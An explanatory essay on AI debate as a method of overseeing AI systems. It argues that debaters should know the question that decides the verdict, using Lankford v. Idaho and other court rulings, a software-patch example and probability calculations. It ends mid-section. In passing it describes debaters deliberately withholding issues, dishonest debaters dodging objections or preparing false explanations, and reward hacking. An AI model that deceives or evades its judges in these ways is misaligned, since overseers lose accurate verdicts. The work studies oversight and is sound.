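# Disclosure of the decisive question in AI debate and other adversarial oversight

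## AI debate and the question it is meant to settle

AI debate is a way of supervising AI systems. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. Developers then reward the winner, hoping that over many rounds the systems learn to give answers that withstand criticism. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a rival method but still ranks debate as the leading protocol of its kind. Debate is one form of adversarial oversight, the broader practice of rewarding AI systems for exposing faults in each other's claims before a judge.

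AI debate relies on each debater to attack the claims it expects to matter to the verdict, so that the judge can see which of them hold up. But a judge can decide a case on a point that neither debater knew was open, and then the claim that settles the outcome goes untested, however good the debaters are. Courts have had the same problem. In *Lankford v. Idaho* (1991), counsel argued over the length of a prison term and the judge imposed a death sentence. For AI debate, nobody seems to have run the direct experiment, which would vary only whether the debaters know the deciding question. The case for telling them rests on argument, analogy and experiments designed for other purposes.

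### Why a weaker judge needs help

Irving and colleagues sort tasks by what a human supervisor can do. A person can perform some tasks, so the system can copy the person. A person cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when a system does them well. In a third group, the system's answers have flaws too subtle for the person to notice, and ordinary feedback goes wrong. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training on their ratings teaches a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. Software is an obvious concern, because a reviewer who programs less well than the system can miss many of its mistakes. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) lists autonomous software engineering among the tasks that developers now train systems to perform.

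Debate rewards a second system for finding flaws in the first system's answer. The second system may allege a flaw that isn't real, so the first gets to respond, and the exchange continues until it reaches something the judge can check. Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

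"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of argument to a point the judge can settle, rather than listing everything relevant about beaches and temperatures. The verdict now depends on passport processing, which nobody mentioned at the start. That does no harm here, because the debaters raised the issue themselves and each can still answer the other. Problems arise when the judge decides on a point the debaters have not addressed.

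### From question to verdict to reward

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google Gemini model on debates about competition-style mathematics. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdicts serve as the reward. In each round of debate, one model plays both solver and critic under different prompts. As solver, it receives a problem, reasons in private and writes a solution with a final answer. As critic, it sees the problem and the visible solution and writes a short critique, capped at 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run. A longer version lets the solver reply.

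A smaller Gemini model, which the team never updates, then reads the exchange and judges whether the solver's final answer is correct. The team samples this judge eight times. If a fraction *r* of the votes goes to the solver, the solver receives a reward of *r* and the critic receives 1 − *r*, less any penalty for exceeding the word limit. For example, a solver with six of the eight votes receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25, before penalties. The training algorithm then adjusts the model towards the outputs that received more reward. The team uses the true answers only to measure how well the judge performs, not to calculate the debate reward.

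In one of their transcripts, the problem gives two sums of ratios of positive numbers *x*, *y* and *z* that add up to 8, and asks for the smallest possible product of the two sums. The solver called the first sum *E* and correctly reduced the product to *E*(8 − *E*). It then substituted the smallest *E* that meets one necessary condition, about 3.62, without checking that any *x*, *y* and *z* produce it. The critic objected that none do, because at that value the cubic equation whose roots should be the three ratios has only one real root. The judge checked the objection, agreed with it and ruled against the solver.

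Scoring rules differ between experiments. Michael and colleagues gave each human debater a score of log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that the judge finally assigned to that debater's answer. If the judge ends at 70 to 30, the scores are about −0.51 and −1.74. Under either rule, the reward depends only on the verdict, not on the judge's reason for it. Over many rounds a debater might learn a judge's habits from its wins and losses, but within a round it has only its instructions and the transcript.

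Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. Experimenters commonly make the system argue for the wrong answer half the time. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a version of a simpler protocol, the single critique, in which one system proposes an answer, a second states once whether it agrees and why, and the judge decides without hearing a rebuttal.

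### What debaters normally know

Several teams have published the prompts they gave their debaters, and the prompts are similar. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran debates on reading comprehension. Their prompt gave each debater the story, the question, two possible answers, and the answer it had to defend. They also told each debater that another debater would defend the other answer, that a judge who could not see the story would pick the winner, and that its goal was to persuade that judge.

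Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, adapted this template to a range of subjects. Where there was no story to withhold, they told the debaters that the judge "may know less than you". Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used much the same instructions for debates about scientific and technological developments. They gave the debaters two opposing statements instead of two answers and forbade them to concede.

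In the standard form of all three experiments, the judge's prompt contains the same question and the same two options as the debaters' prompts. The experimenters therefore routinely meet the most basic condition, that the debaters argue about the question the judge has to answer, and they have little reason to remark on it. Unlike a real work product, a benchmark question comes with its answers, and nobody who uses the result cares about anything else.

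### Stated question and decisive question

Suppose a company's invoice export crashes for customers with long histories, and an AI agent submits a patch. The company sets up a debate, telling one debater to argue that the patch fixes the bug and the other to argue that it does not. But the judge accepts or rejects the patch based on whether it exposes user data. The patch writes each failed record, including the customer's name, to a log that outside contractors can read.

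The question the company gave the debaters, whether the patch fixes the bug, is the *stated question*. The *decisive question* is the one whose answer determines the verdict, here whether the patch exposes user data. *Disclosure* means telling the participants the decisive question while they can still argue about it. Data exposure is an *undisclosed issue* if they are never told that it will affect the outcome. *Contest* means testing of a claim by an opponent who gains if the claim fails. The *ground of decision* is the judge's reason for the verdict.

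A question is decisive if reversing the judge's answer to it would change the verdict while the patch, the transcript and the judge's other opinions stayed the same. In symbols, let *F* be 1 if the judge believes that the patch fixes the bug and 0 if not, let *E* be 1 if the judge believes that it exposes data and 0 if not, and let the verdict *V* be 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. In the example, *V* = 1 − *E*. Changing *F* never changes *V*, so arguing about whether the patch fixes the bug can't affect the verdict, however good or long the argument is.

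The variables stand for what the judge believes, which may be false. If a later line of the patch strips the names out before anything reaches the log, and the judge overlooks that line, the judge rejects a harmless patch. The debater defending the patch could have pointed to the line in one sentence, but had no reason to. It is just as possible that the judge looks for a leak, misses it and accepts the patch.

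An issue can also be contested without anyone having disclosed it. The debater attacking the patch may raise the log on a hunch, and its opponent may reply. A disclosed issue can also go uncontested if neither debater can say anything useful about it. Elasky and colleagues' experiment is probably the closest published setting to the patch example, since their judges labelled solutions to programming problems as correct or incorrect, and the labels stood in for a training reward. But those were competition problems, where correct means passing a set of tests, and they involved nothing like the contractors' log.

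### Four things a participant may or may not know

"Telling the debaters what the case is about" runs together several things that an experimenter can disclose or withhold separately.

The obvious one is the question. In the patch case the debaters know about the bug and do not know about the data.

Debaters may also not know which answers the judge is allowed to give. Khan and colleagues' debaters knew that the judge had to choose between two options, while Irving and colleagues let the debaters propose the answers themselves. Suppose the judge of the patch can also accept it on the condition that someone deletes the logging line. Debaters who believe the judge can only accept or reject the patch will not argue for this third verdict, even if both can see that it is the sensible one.

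The judge also applies a standard, which covers how sure the judge has to be, what evidence counts, and what to do in case of doubt. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* treats such directions to the judge as part of the debate protocol. The published prompts do not always give the debaters the same standard as the judge. In the mathematics experiment, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues instructed the judge to mark a solution incorrect if it cites an advanced result without proving it. Their ordinary prompts for the solver and the critic contain no such rule, though the prompt for a deliberately deceptive solver does forbid unproved citations. They also told the solver that its reasoning and its final answer were both critical to the decision, but told the judge to base the decision on the final answer.

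Khan and colleagues' prompts show the opposite mismatch. Their debaters received a list of judging criteria, with deductions for repeating an argument and points for giving the judge good context. The printed judge prompt has no such list and instructs the judge to pick the correct answer and distrust unverified quotations. A debater can therefore be misinformed about the standard as well as uninformed. This does not prove that the difference changed any verdict, but it does show how easily two prompts can come to differ even when the same people write both.

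The line between a standard and a question is not sharp. "Reject if in doubt" is plainly a standard. The rule about unproved citations also looks like a standard, but it raises a question about the particular solution (does it cite an advanced result without proof?), and a solver with the right answer could lose because of that question. For disclosure, it is safer to treat such a rule as another question that may be decisive.

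Finally, participants may or may not know how the verdict will be used. The solver's prompt in the mathematics experiment mentions that winning brings a reward. Khan and colleagues' debaters were told only that the judge would decide the winner. If the patch is rejected, the agent might have to try again or might lose its access to the codebase, and the debaters could argue competently about the bug without knowing which.

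### Two harder cases

The definitions are easy to apply when one issue decides the outcome. Suppose instead that the judge accepts the patch only if it fixes the bug and exposes no data, so that *V* = *F*(1 − *E*). The decisive question then depends on what the judge believes about both issues.

| Does the patch fix the bug? | Does it expose data? | Verdict | Change of belief that would reverse the verdict |
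|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Accept | Either one alone |
| Yes | Yes | Reject | Exposure |
| No | No | Reject | The fix |
| No | Yes | Reject | Only both together |

A judge who thinks that the patch both fails and leaks has two sufficient reasons to reject it. Reversing either belief alone would not change the verdict, so the simple test, which reverses one belief at a time, wrongly finds no decisive question. A better test finds the smallest sets of beliefs whose joint reversal would change the verdict and counts every question in such a set as decisive. For this judge, the decisive questions are whether the patch works and whether it leaks. The patch's defender has to win on both, and so needs to know about both.

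Which question is decisive depends on the finished verdict, but disclosure has to come while the debaters can still respond, when nobody knows which row of the table the case will end in. The debaters therefore need to know every question that *could* prove decisive under the judge's rule, which in this version of the example means both questions.

The other hard case is a judge who cannot say what decided the verdict. A human reviewer may reject the patch because something seems wrong, without knowing what. A model will give reasons on request, but they may not match what produced the verdict. The definition still applies, because it concerns how the verdict depends on the judge's beliefs, whether or not the judge can describe them. One then has to find the decisive question by experiment, for example by submitting the same transcript with a version of the patch that logs no personal data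 and seeing whether the verdict changes.

With a model judge, repeated sampling makes such a comparison somewhat more precise. Suppose the judge casts eight votes on the patch, the number used in the mathematics experiment. Two accept it, three reject it because they find that the bug persists, and three reject it because the log exposes personal data. The agent's side earns 0.25, and no single objection explains that reward. If removing the personal data changed only the last three votes, the reward would rise to 0.625, so the exposure issue lowers it by 0.375. An issue can therefore be decisive to a degree, which seems the right way to think about any judge whose verdicts vary between samples.

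Human judges are harder to rerun, although Michael and colleagues had theirs report a probability on every turn and showed it to the debaters. Debaters can infer from a sudden drop after a particular speech roughly where the judge's doubts lie, but not what the doubts are.

These methods have limits. Editing the patch may also change other things that affect the judge's decision, such as the patch's length and readability. And a judge who feels only a vague unease may have no separate belief about data exposure to reverse. In that case, there may be no fact about which question was decisive, and so nothing definite to disclose.

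## When a court decides an issue the parties did not know was open

Courts dealt with undisclosed issues long before AI developers did. In *Lankford v. Idaho* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1991), two lawyers had argued over how long a man should spend in prison, while the trial judge was considering a death sentence without telling them.

### The hearing

Idaho charged Bryan Lankford and his older brother Mark with beating Robert and Cheryl Bravence to death at their campsite in June 1983. At the arraignment, the trial judge told Bryan that he could receive life imprisonment or death. The prosecutor came to believe that Mark had killed both victims, and agreed to a plea deal that would have given Bryan a minimum of ten years. The judge would not commit to that sentence, so the case went to trial. Idaho law allowed the jury to convict Bryan of first-degree murder for helping with the robbery in which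 the couple died, even if he struck nobody. The jury found him guilty on both counts.

In Idaho the judge alone chose the sentence. At the defence's request, Lankford's judge ordered the State to say in writing whether it would seek the death penalty and, if so, which aggravating circumstances (the facts that the statute treats as grounds for a death sentence) it would rely on. A week later the prosecutor replied that he would not recommend death. Over the next month the court dealt with several requests from Lankford and his new lawyer, and nobody mentioned a death sentence.

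At the sentencing hearing on 12 October 1984, the prosecutor offered no new evidence, explained why he had not recommended death, and asked for a life sentence with parole possible after ten to twenty years. Defence witnesses described Bryan as nonviolent and dominated by his brother. Bryan's lawyer asked for concurrent life sentences, which would have made him eligible for parole in ten years, less time already served. She argued against consecutive sentences, which would have meant twenty years, and against a fixed life term, which would have meant at least forty.

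The judge then gave a long statement in which he called Bryan Lankford a liar, said that the crimes deserved more than the State had recommended, and listed the sentences he could impose, with death between a fixed forty-year term and a fixed life sentence. The following Monday he spent the day on Mark's sentencing, recalled Bryan at 9:38 p.m., and sentenced him to death. His written findings treated the brothers as equally culpable and relied on five aggravating circumstances, which he had not identified before.

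The stated question was what kind of prison sentence Lankford should serve, but the decisive question was whether the State should execute him. Neither the prosecutor nor the defence knew this, and nobody at the hearing argued for or against the five aggravating circumstances.

### What the lawyer would have argued

The Supreme Court reversed, five to four. Lankford accepted that the prosecutor's recommendation did not bind the judge, and Idaho accepted that a hearing would be unfair if the defendant had no notice of a possible death sentence. They disagreed about whether Lankford had received that notice.

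Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, thought that the statute and the warning at arraignment would have been enough notice if nothing else had happened. But the judge had then ordered the State to declare its intentions, and the State said it would not seek the death penalty. By the time of the hearing, Stevens wrote, "the silent judge was the only person in the courtroom who knew" the real issue. He compared the judge's order to a pretrial order limiting the issues, which saves time by letting lawyers ignore whatever is no longer in dispute. If the State had listed three aggravating circumstances, the defence could reasonably have prepared for only those three. Since the State disclaimed the death penalty, the defence could reasonably leave it out of its preparation. Such orders would be pointless if lawyers could not safely rely on them.

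He gave three examples of what Lankford's lawyer could have argued if she had known:

- Earlier decisions restrict the death penalty for people who take part in a robbery in which somebody else does the killing. She could have argued that Lankford's part was too small. A dissenting justice on the Idaho Supreme Court thought that it was.
- The judge found the murders "especially heinous, atrocious or cruel". She could have disputed this finding, which was doubtful even for the actual killer and more doubtful for an accomplice.
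- She could have offered the results of two lie-detector tests. Idaho courts do not ordinarily admit such tests, so she had no reason to bring them up in an argument about prison terms. In a capital case, however, the sentencing court must consider almost any mitigating evidence, and she could have argued that this included the tests.

The sentence seems to have rested largely on the judge's disbelief of Lankford's testimony, which is why Stevens gave weight to the lie-detector tests. Lankford's lawyer later claimed the tests showed that Lankford was truthful when he denied involvement in the killings, though Stevens also described the results as not entirely satisfactory.

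A participant can know that a fact matters and still argue about it less well because it does not know what the fact will decide. The lawyers did argue about how much of the blame belonged to Mark, which was the fact behind the death sentence, and the defence called witnesses on it. But because the defence thought only prison terms were at stake, it argued without evidence it might have been able to use in a capital case.

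Stevens held that the lack of notice had created an "impermissible risk" that the adversary process had malfunctioned, which was enough to reverse. He did not find that any of these arguments would have saved Lankford, and he limited the ruling to capital cases. *Lankford* is therefore good evidence that five experienced judges thought silence dangerous, but it does not show how often silence leads to a wrong result.

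### The case that Lankford already had notice

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the four dissenters, thought Idaho had already told Lankford what he needed to know. The statute allowed only two punishments for first-degree murder, death and life imprisonment, and the judge had read the law aloud at the arraignment and asked whether Lankford understood. If the judge found even one aggravating circumstance, he had to impose death unless the mitigating circumstances outweighed it. The two guilty verdicts had already established one of the listed circumstances, committing another murder at the same time. Idaho's courts had also held that prosecutors' sentencing recommendations were purely advisory. So, in his view, any lawyer who knew the case and the statute should have seen that the judge would have to weigh life against death, whatever the prosecutor recommended.

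On Scalia's reading, the judge's order only required the prosecutor to state his intentions. At most, it might also have prevented him from arguing for a death sentence at the hearing. Because the defence had asked for the order, it was not evidence that the judge meant to follow the prosecutor's wishes. In the same exchange, the judge had also said that he would need to inquire into aggravating circumstances whether or not the State sought the death penalty.

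Stevens replied that the judge had made this remark to Lankford's previous lawyer, before the State gave its answer. The new lawyer had to proceed without a transcript. Scalia did not think this excused her, because she could have asked the previous lawyer, whom the judge had ordered to remain available to help.

Scalia also doubted that she had believed a death sentence was impossible. She had argued against life without parole even though the prosecutor had recommended a lighter sentence, so she evidently knew that the judge could exceed the recommendation. She did not object when the judge mentioned death at the end of the hearing, though she objected to something else shortly afterwards. Perhaps she thought a death sentence very unlikely and kept quiet to avoid suggesting it to the judge.

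That last possibility matters for AI debate too. If the debater defending the software patch in the earlier example never mentions the log that exposes customer data, it may have failed to identify the log as important, or it may have left it out deliberately in case the judge had not noticed. The transcript does not show which, so an experimenter would have to control what the debater was told.

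The two opinions differ mainly on whether a general warning still gives notice after a later, narrower message, and less on the importance of notice. Scalia accepted that Lankford would have had a case if the judge had explicitly limited the issues. Suppose that the debaters' instructions include the company's whole review policy, which lists data exposure as one of forty grounds for rejecting a patch, and end with the question of whether this patch fixes the bug. The debaters have notice of the data issue on Scalia's approach, but on Stevens's approach the final question may well have taken that notice away.

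Stevens's approach seems the better guide for AI debate. Scalia worried that if courts excused unreasonable misunderstandings of the law, they would have to keep deciding how much ignorance was too much. A legal system has good reason to avoid that, but a developer can simply rewrite instructions that its debaters misread. The developer needs to know what the debaters thought was at issue when they chose their arguments, and gains nothing by showing that they should have known better.

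### Who chooses the issues

Under a related principle in American courts, called *party presentation*, the parties choose the issues in a case and the judges generally decide only those.

In *Greenlaw v. United States* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule to a sentence that was plainly too short. A trial court had sentenced Michael Greenlaw to 442 months for drug and firearms offences, mistakenly giving him ten years on one count with a statutory minimum of twenty-five. Greenlaw appealed for a shorter sentence. The government pointed out the mistake to argue that his sentence was not too long, but did not ask for an increase. The appeals court added fifteen years anyway, for a total of 622 months. The Supreme Court vacated that judgment, holding that an appeals court could not lengthen the sentence on its own initiative when the government had not appealed.

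Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, reasoned that parties know what is best for them. She also quoted an appeals judge's remark that lawyers almost always know much more about their cases than the judges do. The Court was also concerned with fair warning, since nothing would have alerted a defendant in Greenlaw's position that his own appeal could lengthen his sentence. But nobody seriously doubted that the statute required the longer sentence. Party presentation left a known legal error in place, so one cannot defend the principle on grounds of accuracy alone.

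In *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020), a U.S. Supreme Court case, the parties did learn of the new issue before the appeals court ruled on it. A jury had convicted Evelyn Sineneng-Smith, an immigration consultant, of encouraging noncitizens to remain in the country unlawfully. She argued on appeal that the statute did not cover her conduct and that, if it did, it violated her own constitutional rights. The appeals court invited three outside organisations to address other questions, including whether the statute restricted too much speech by other people. It gave the organisations twenty minutes of oral argument and her lawyer ten, then struck down the statute because it restricted too much protected speech.

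Her lawyer had been free to respond and had adopted the organisations' argument, but the Supreme Court still unanimously vacated the judgment because the appeals court had replaced the parties' case with its own. So a court can disclose the decisive question and still violate the principle of party presentation. Ginsburg added that the principle is "supple, not ironclad", and listed recent cases in which the Supreme Court had itself asked for further argument on points such as whether it could hear the case.

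In *Clark v. Sweeney* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed an appeals court's order for a new trial because the order rested on a claim that the defendant had never made and the State had never had the chance to answer. During Jeremiah Sweeney's murder trial, a juror visited the crime scene and told the other jurors about it. The trial court dismissed him, and the remaining eleven convicted Sweeney. Sweeney later claimed that his lawyer should have asked for the others to be questioned. The appeals court ordered a new trial on a different ground, a combination of failures by the juror, the judge and the lawyer, without giving the parties a chance to address it.

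Six months later, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the same appeals court for a similar reason in *Margolin v. NAIJ* (2026). An association of immigration judges was challenging a rule about their public speeches. The parties disagreed over whether a federal employment statute kept this particular challenge out of the district court. The appeals court agreed with the government that the statute covered the challenge, but then asked whether the statute's system for handling complaints still worked as Congress had intended. It sent the case back for fact-finding on that question, "without giving either side a chance to address its theory".

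Rory Little objected on SCOTUSblog that the opinion in *Clark* cites no statute or constitutional provision for the principle of party presentation. The notice requirement in *Lankford*, by contrast, rests on the constitutional guarantee of due process.

Developers have a more practical reason not to copy party presentation into AI debate. If neither debater mentions the data leak, a judge who follows the principle strictly would have to ignore it and accept the patch. In court, a party can usually give up an argument because the case belongs to that party, but the debaters have no such claim on the patch. The leak would harm the company and its customers, who would want the judge to raise it.

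However, a judge who thinks of a new issue should raise it while the debaters can still respond, because otherwise the participant who knows least about the case decides it alone. Ginsburg's point about lawyers' superior knowledge carries over well here, since experimenters often give debaters information that the judge lacks. Khan and colleagues, for example, let their debaters read a story that the judge could not see.

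### Fairness and accuracy

Stevens supported his ruling with a passage that Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote in 1951. Frankfurter thought that nobody had found a better way to reach the truth, or to create the feeling that justice has been done, than to give a person notice of the case against him and an opportunity to meet it. These are two different reasons for giving notice, and one can apply without the other.

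Even if someone could prove that nothing his lawyer might have said would have changed Lankford's sentence, the hearing would still have been unfair to him, because the State would have sentenced him to death without letting him answer the case for it. But there would be no complaint about accuracy, since the result would have been the same.

Only the concern for accuracy carries over to AI debate. In the example given in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a debater whose answer the judge doubts receives at worst a small negative reward. A future AI system may have interests that make it wrong to treat it this way, but developers set up debates to get correct verdicts, not to benefit the debaters. Telling the debaters the decisive question is therefore worthwhile to the extent that it makes the verdicts more accurate.

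This makes the case for disclosure weaker than the legal one in one respect, since a developer may withhold information whenever this does not harm the verdict. It also makes the case testable, because although a court can require notice without measuring its effect, a developer can run the same debate with and without it.

The fairness reason can still apply to people outside the debate. If an insurer used two AI systems to argue over whether to pay a claim, it might have a duty to tell the claimant what the deciding issue was, regardless of what it told the debaters.

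### Where the comparison with courts fails

Evidence law governs what advocates may put before a judge or jury whose judgment they might distort, so it seems at first to offer AI developers more than the law of notice does. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact more or less probable and that fact matters in deciding the case. Courts generally admit relevant evidence, with exceptions for some kinds that tend to mislead, such as character evidence offered to prove that a person acted in character. A judge may also exclude relevant evidence if the danger of prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value.

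A developer could train debaters to avoid the kinds of argument that these rules exclude, or have a mediator remove such arguments before the judge sees the transcript. Either measure would require knowing what the verdict might depend on, because that determines which facts are "of consequence." Lankford's lie-detector tests, for example, were of no use in an argument about prison terms but might have been important in one about a death sentence.

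But the long history of evidence rules does not show that they help people find the truth. They may have survived because they suit the legal system in other ways, and the people who wrote them may have been wrong about what misleads a jury. One could reply that the law mostly pursues its other aims through other rules. For instance, time limits on lawsuits help settle matters for good, and the high standard of proof in criminal cases lets some guilty people go free to avoid punishing innocent ones. But some evidence rules also serve aims other than truth. Lawyer-client privilege protects the relationship by keeping the pair's conversations out of court, even when a conversation would settle the case. A developer who wants to borrow a legal rule therefore has to ask what the rule is for, as with the rule about notice.

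A deeper difficulty is that both *Lankford* and AI debate rely on an assumption about what adversarial argument achieves. In *Lankford*, Stevens assumed that argument between opponents tends to bring out the truth, and cited earlier judicial statements to the same effect. *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate* says the similar assumption for AI debate is that, as debaters become more skilled, their best strategy becomes making valid arguments for true conclusions. It adds that it is hard to know whether this is true.

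If the assumption is false, disclosure may do harm. A debater who learns that the verdict will depend on data exposure might find the line of code that strips the customers' names from the log. It might also use the warning to prepare a plausible but false explanation of why the contractors cannot read the log. The FAR.AI talk describes a partial safeguard in which debaters back their factual claims with evidence, such as code the judge can run. This would help with claims about the log, but less with claims that are harder to check directly.

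Courts also have ways of discovering that a hearing went wrong. Lankford heard the judge read out the findings, and his lawyer could compare them with what the two sides had argued. Lankford appealed to the Idaho Supreme Court, which upheld the sentence by three votes to two on its second review, and then to the U.S. Supreme Court. A debater in training usually has no comparable way to learn what decided the case or to appeal. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the judge's votes went directly into the reward. If a debater lost the patch case because of the log, it would receive a lower reward without learning why, and training might make it less likely to use a sound argument about the bug.

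## Why contest depends on knowing what is at issue

The ruling in *Lankford* rested on a claim about how lawyers behave: they prepare for the issues they believe are open and leave the others alone. The corresponding argument for AI debate goes like this:

1. Debaters look for evidence and objections where they expect that finding them will help them win.
2. They cannot look everywhere or say everything, because their time for searching and speaking is limited.
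3. The judge relies on each debater to find the faults in the other's case.
4. So if the verdict turns on an issue that the debaters did not know about, it probably rests on claims that nobody tested.

The conclusion is only probable because each premise has exceptions. A capable debater might guess the issue, a cautious one might cover it along with many others, and a sceptical judge might refuse to believe anything the debaters did not argue about.

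### Where debaters look

In the patch example, the attacking debater can search by reading files, running tests or thinking through possible objections, all of which use up a budget. The value of one more search for a data leak depends on the chance that there is a leak, the chance that the search finds it, and the chance that finding it changes the verdict. A debater that believes the case is only about the bug puts the chance of a leak changing the verdict at zero, so it has no reason to look for one, even if it thinks a leak is likely.

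The experiments in *Information Gatekeepers* support part of this. Human subjects acted as adversaries who gathered evidence at a cost. They gathered more evidence when their own cost was low and when the other side's cost was high, and their behaviour was close to what the theory predicted, with mistakes about 15% of the time. This is evidence that adversaries adjust how much they search to what it costs them. Inferring that they also adjust it to what they expect to gain is a small further step.

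Experts on opposing sides may still fail to gather the relevant information. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* models experts who invest in information, reveal what helps their side and conceal the rest. Its main result is that adding another expert, even one on the opposite side, can leave the decision maker worse off, because each expert then has less reason to invest in information. The experts therefore know less, though they are as willing as before to reveal what they know.

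Neither work is about language models, which may not weigh costs and benefits. But a model that just follows its instructions would leave the same gap, since a prompt about whether the patch fixes the bug will mostly produce arguments about the bug. Training could narrow the gap if verdicts depended on data exposure often enough for the rewards to train the debaters to check for leaks.

### Guessing the issue

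An issue can be worth investigating even when a debater is not sure that it matters. Suppose the attacking debater can make ten searches. There is a 0.3 chance that the bug remains and a 0.3 chance that the patch leaks data. If a flaw exists, each search for it independently succeeds with probability 0.2. The debater thinks there is a probability *p* that the judge will base the decision on data exposure, and that otherwise the judge will base it on the bug.

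The tenth search for the bug is worth much less than the first, because it only helps if the first nine missed, which has probability 0.8⁹, or about 0.13. The debater gains by moving that search to the leak if *p* is greater than 0.13 × (1 − *p*), which works out at about 0.12. Below that threshold it should spend all ten searches on the bug. Above it, the best division changes with *p*:

| Debater's probability that data exposure decides | Searches for a leak | Chance of finding a leak that exists |
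|---|---|---|
| Below 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.89 |

Guessing is only a partial answer, as these invented numbers illustrate. A debater with a reasonable suspicion finds the leak about half the time, and one that knows the issue finds it about nine times in ten. A debater with only a faint suspicion does no better than one with none.

Some issues are easier to guess than others. Personal data in logs is a standard concern in code review, so a capable model may well raise it unprompted. The model would find it much harder to guess that outside contractors can read this particular log, if only the company knows that. The objection is therefore strongest for issues that any expert would recognise and weakest for those that depend on the judge's own situation.

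If only one debater correctly guesses the decisive question, that can be enough, as long as the other still has a turn to reply. Under the single-critique protocol, the judge would hear the accusation but no reply.

### Covering everything

A cautious debater could avoid guessing by checking every ground on which the judge might reject the patch. With forty grounds and forty searches, it can search each one once, which gives it a 0.2 chance of finding a leak if there is one. It would need four hundred searches to check all forty grounds as thoroughly as the informed debater checks one.

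A human lawyer usually couldn't search every possible ground for a decision. An AI debater may be able to, and it only has to report the searches that find something. So where searching takes little effort and someone can list the possible grounds in advance, searching them all is a substitute for disclosure. It doesn't help with a ground that nobody has listed.

Speaking time is harder to expand, because a judge has to read what the debaters write. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates they ran at OpenAI in late 2019, with people standing in for AI debaters. The debaters argued about physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. Under the rules they eventually preferred, a debater had 250 characters for a claim and its supporting points, and another 250 for all its objections to the other side's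 argument, so a debater with forty objections would have had about six characters for each.

The team's earlier free-text debates gave debaters more room to argue, but the dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend to misunderstand it or answer with another question, and judges struggled to track which objections still needed an answer. Debates remained unreliable even when able, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. These were informal trials rather than controlled comparisons, but they suggest that when a debater raises every possible objection, judges may overlook the one that matters.

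### What silence is worth

Suppose the debate ends and neither side has mentioned a leak. What the judge should conclude depends on whether anybody looked for one.

Take the same numbers as before. If the patch leaks, ten searches all miss the leak with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. If it does not leak, they find nothing for certain. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a leak in light of the searches, then yields

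P(leak | ten fruitless searches) = (0.3 × 0.107) / (0.3 × 0.107 + 0.7) ≈ 0.04.

If nobody searched, the probability of a leak is still 0.3, but the transcript could be identical to one where someone searched and found nothing. A judge who wrongly assumes that someone searched will think that about four patches in a hundred leak, when thirty do.

Usually the judge won't know whether a silent opponent has searched. If the opponent is equally likely to have searched ten times or not at all, the probability of a leak after silence is about 0.19. Even if the judge is 90% sure that the opponent searched, the probability is about 0.08, nearly twice what it would be if the judge were certain. So a small doubt about whether the opponent knew what was at issue removes much of the reassurance that silence gives.

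The calculation also assumes that a debater reports any leak it finds and, more generously, that its searches are independent. Suppose instead that the debater can never recognise half of all leaks and finds each of the others with probability 0.4 per search. The average chance of finding a leak is still 0.2 per search, but after ten searches that find nothing, the probability of a leak is about 0.18. Two copies of the same model may well share such blind spots, and being told the decisive question would not remove them.

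Barnes and colleagues' rules told the judge what to infer from points the debaters left uncontested. A debater could either concede an objection or challenge it, and a challenged objection could become the subject of another round. If the debate stopped because the debaters had conceded every objection, even though the rules allowed another round, the judge was to assume that they would probably have accepted each conceded objection after hearing it debated. The judge was also to assume that no other claim faced an obvious objection that they would probably have accepted.

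They did not give this instruction when the debate had reached its maximum number of rounds. That makes sense, since a debater who has run out of rounds may have more to say. For the same reason, the instruction should not apply to a debater who stayed silent without knowing that a claim mattered. Their protocol largely avoids this problem because each new round is about a named claim, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. In the patch debate, however, a judge following the instruction might conclude that the log is safe because neither debater objected to it, even though neither had a reason to think about it.

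A debater's silence can mislead even when both debaters know the question. Barnes and colleagues describe a dishonest debater who makes a very large argument with a small flaw. The honest debater may know the argument is flawed but be unable to locate the flaw, and the rules then count the argument as correct. They had not solved this problem when they wrote.

One could try to find out what a party has withheld. Fluet and Lanzi, in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, model a court in which two opposed parties gather evidence and choose what to show. A party may then question its opponent to persuade the court that the opponent held something back. They conclude that such questioning makes the court's decisions worse unless there are appropriate safeguards. It also does not help when neither party looked for the relevant evidence.

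### The sceptical judge

A judge could instead treat silence as a bad sign. Economists have studied this response in detail, and it works very well under the right conditions.

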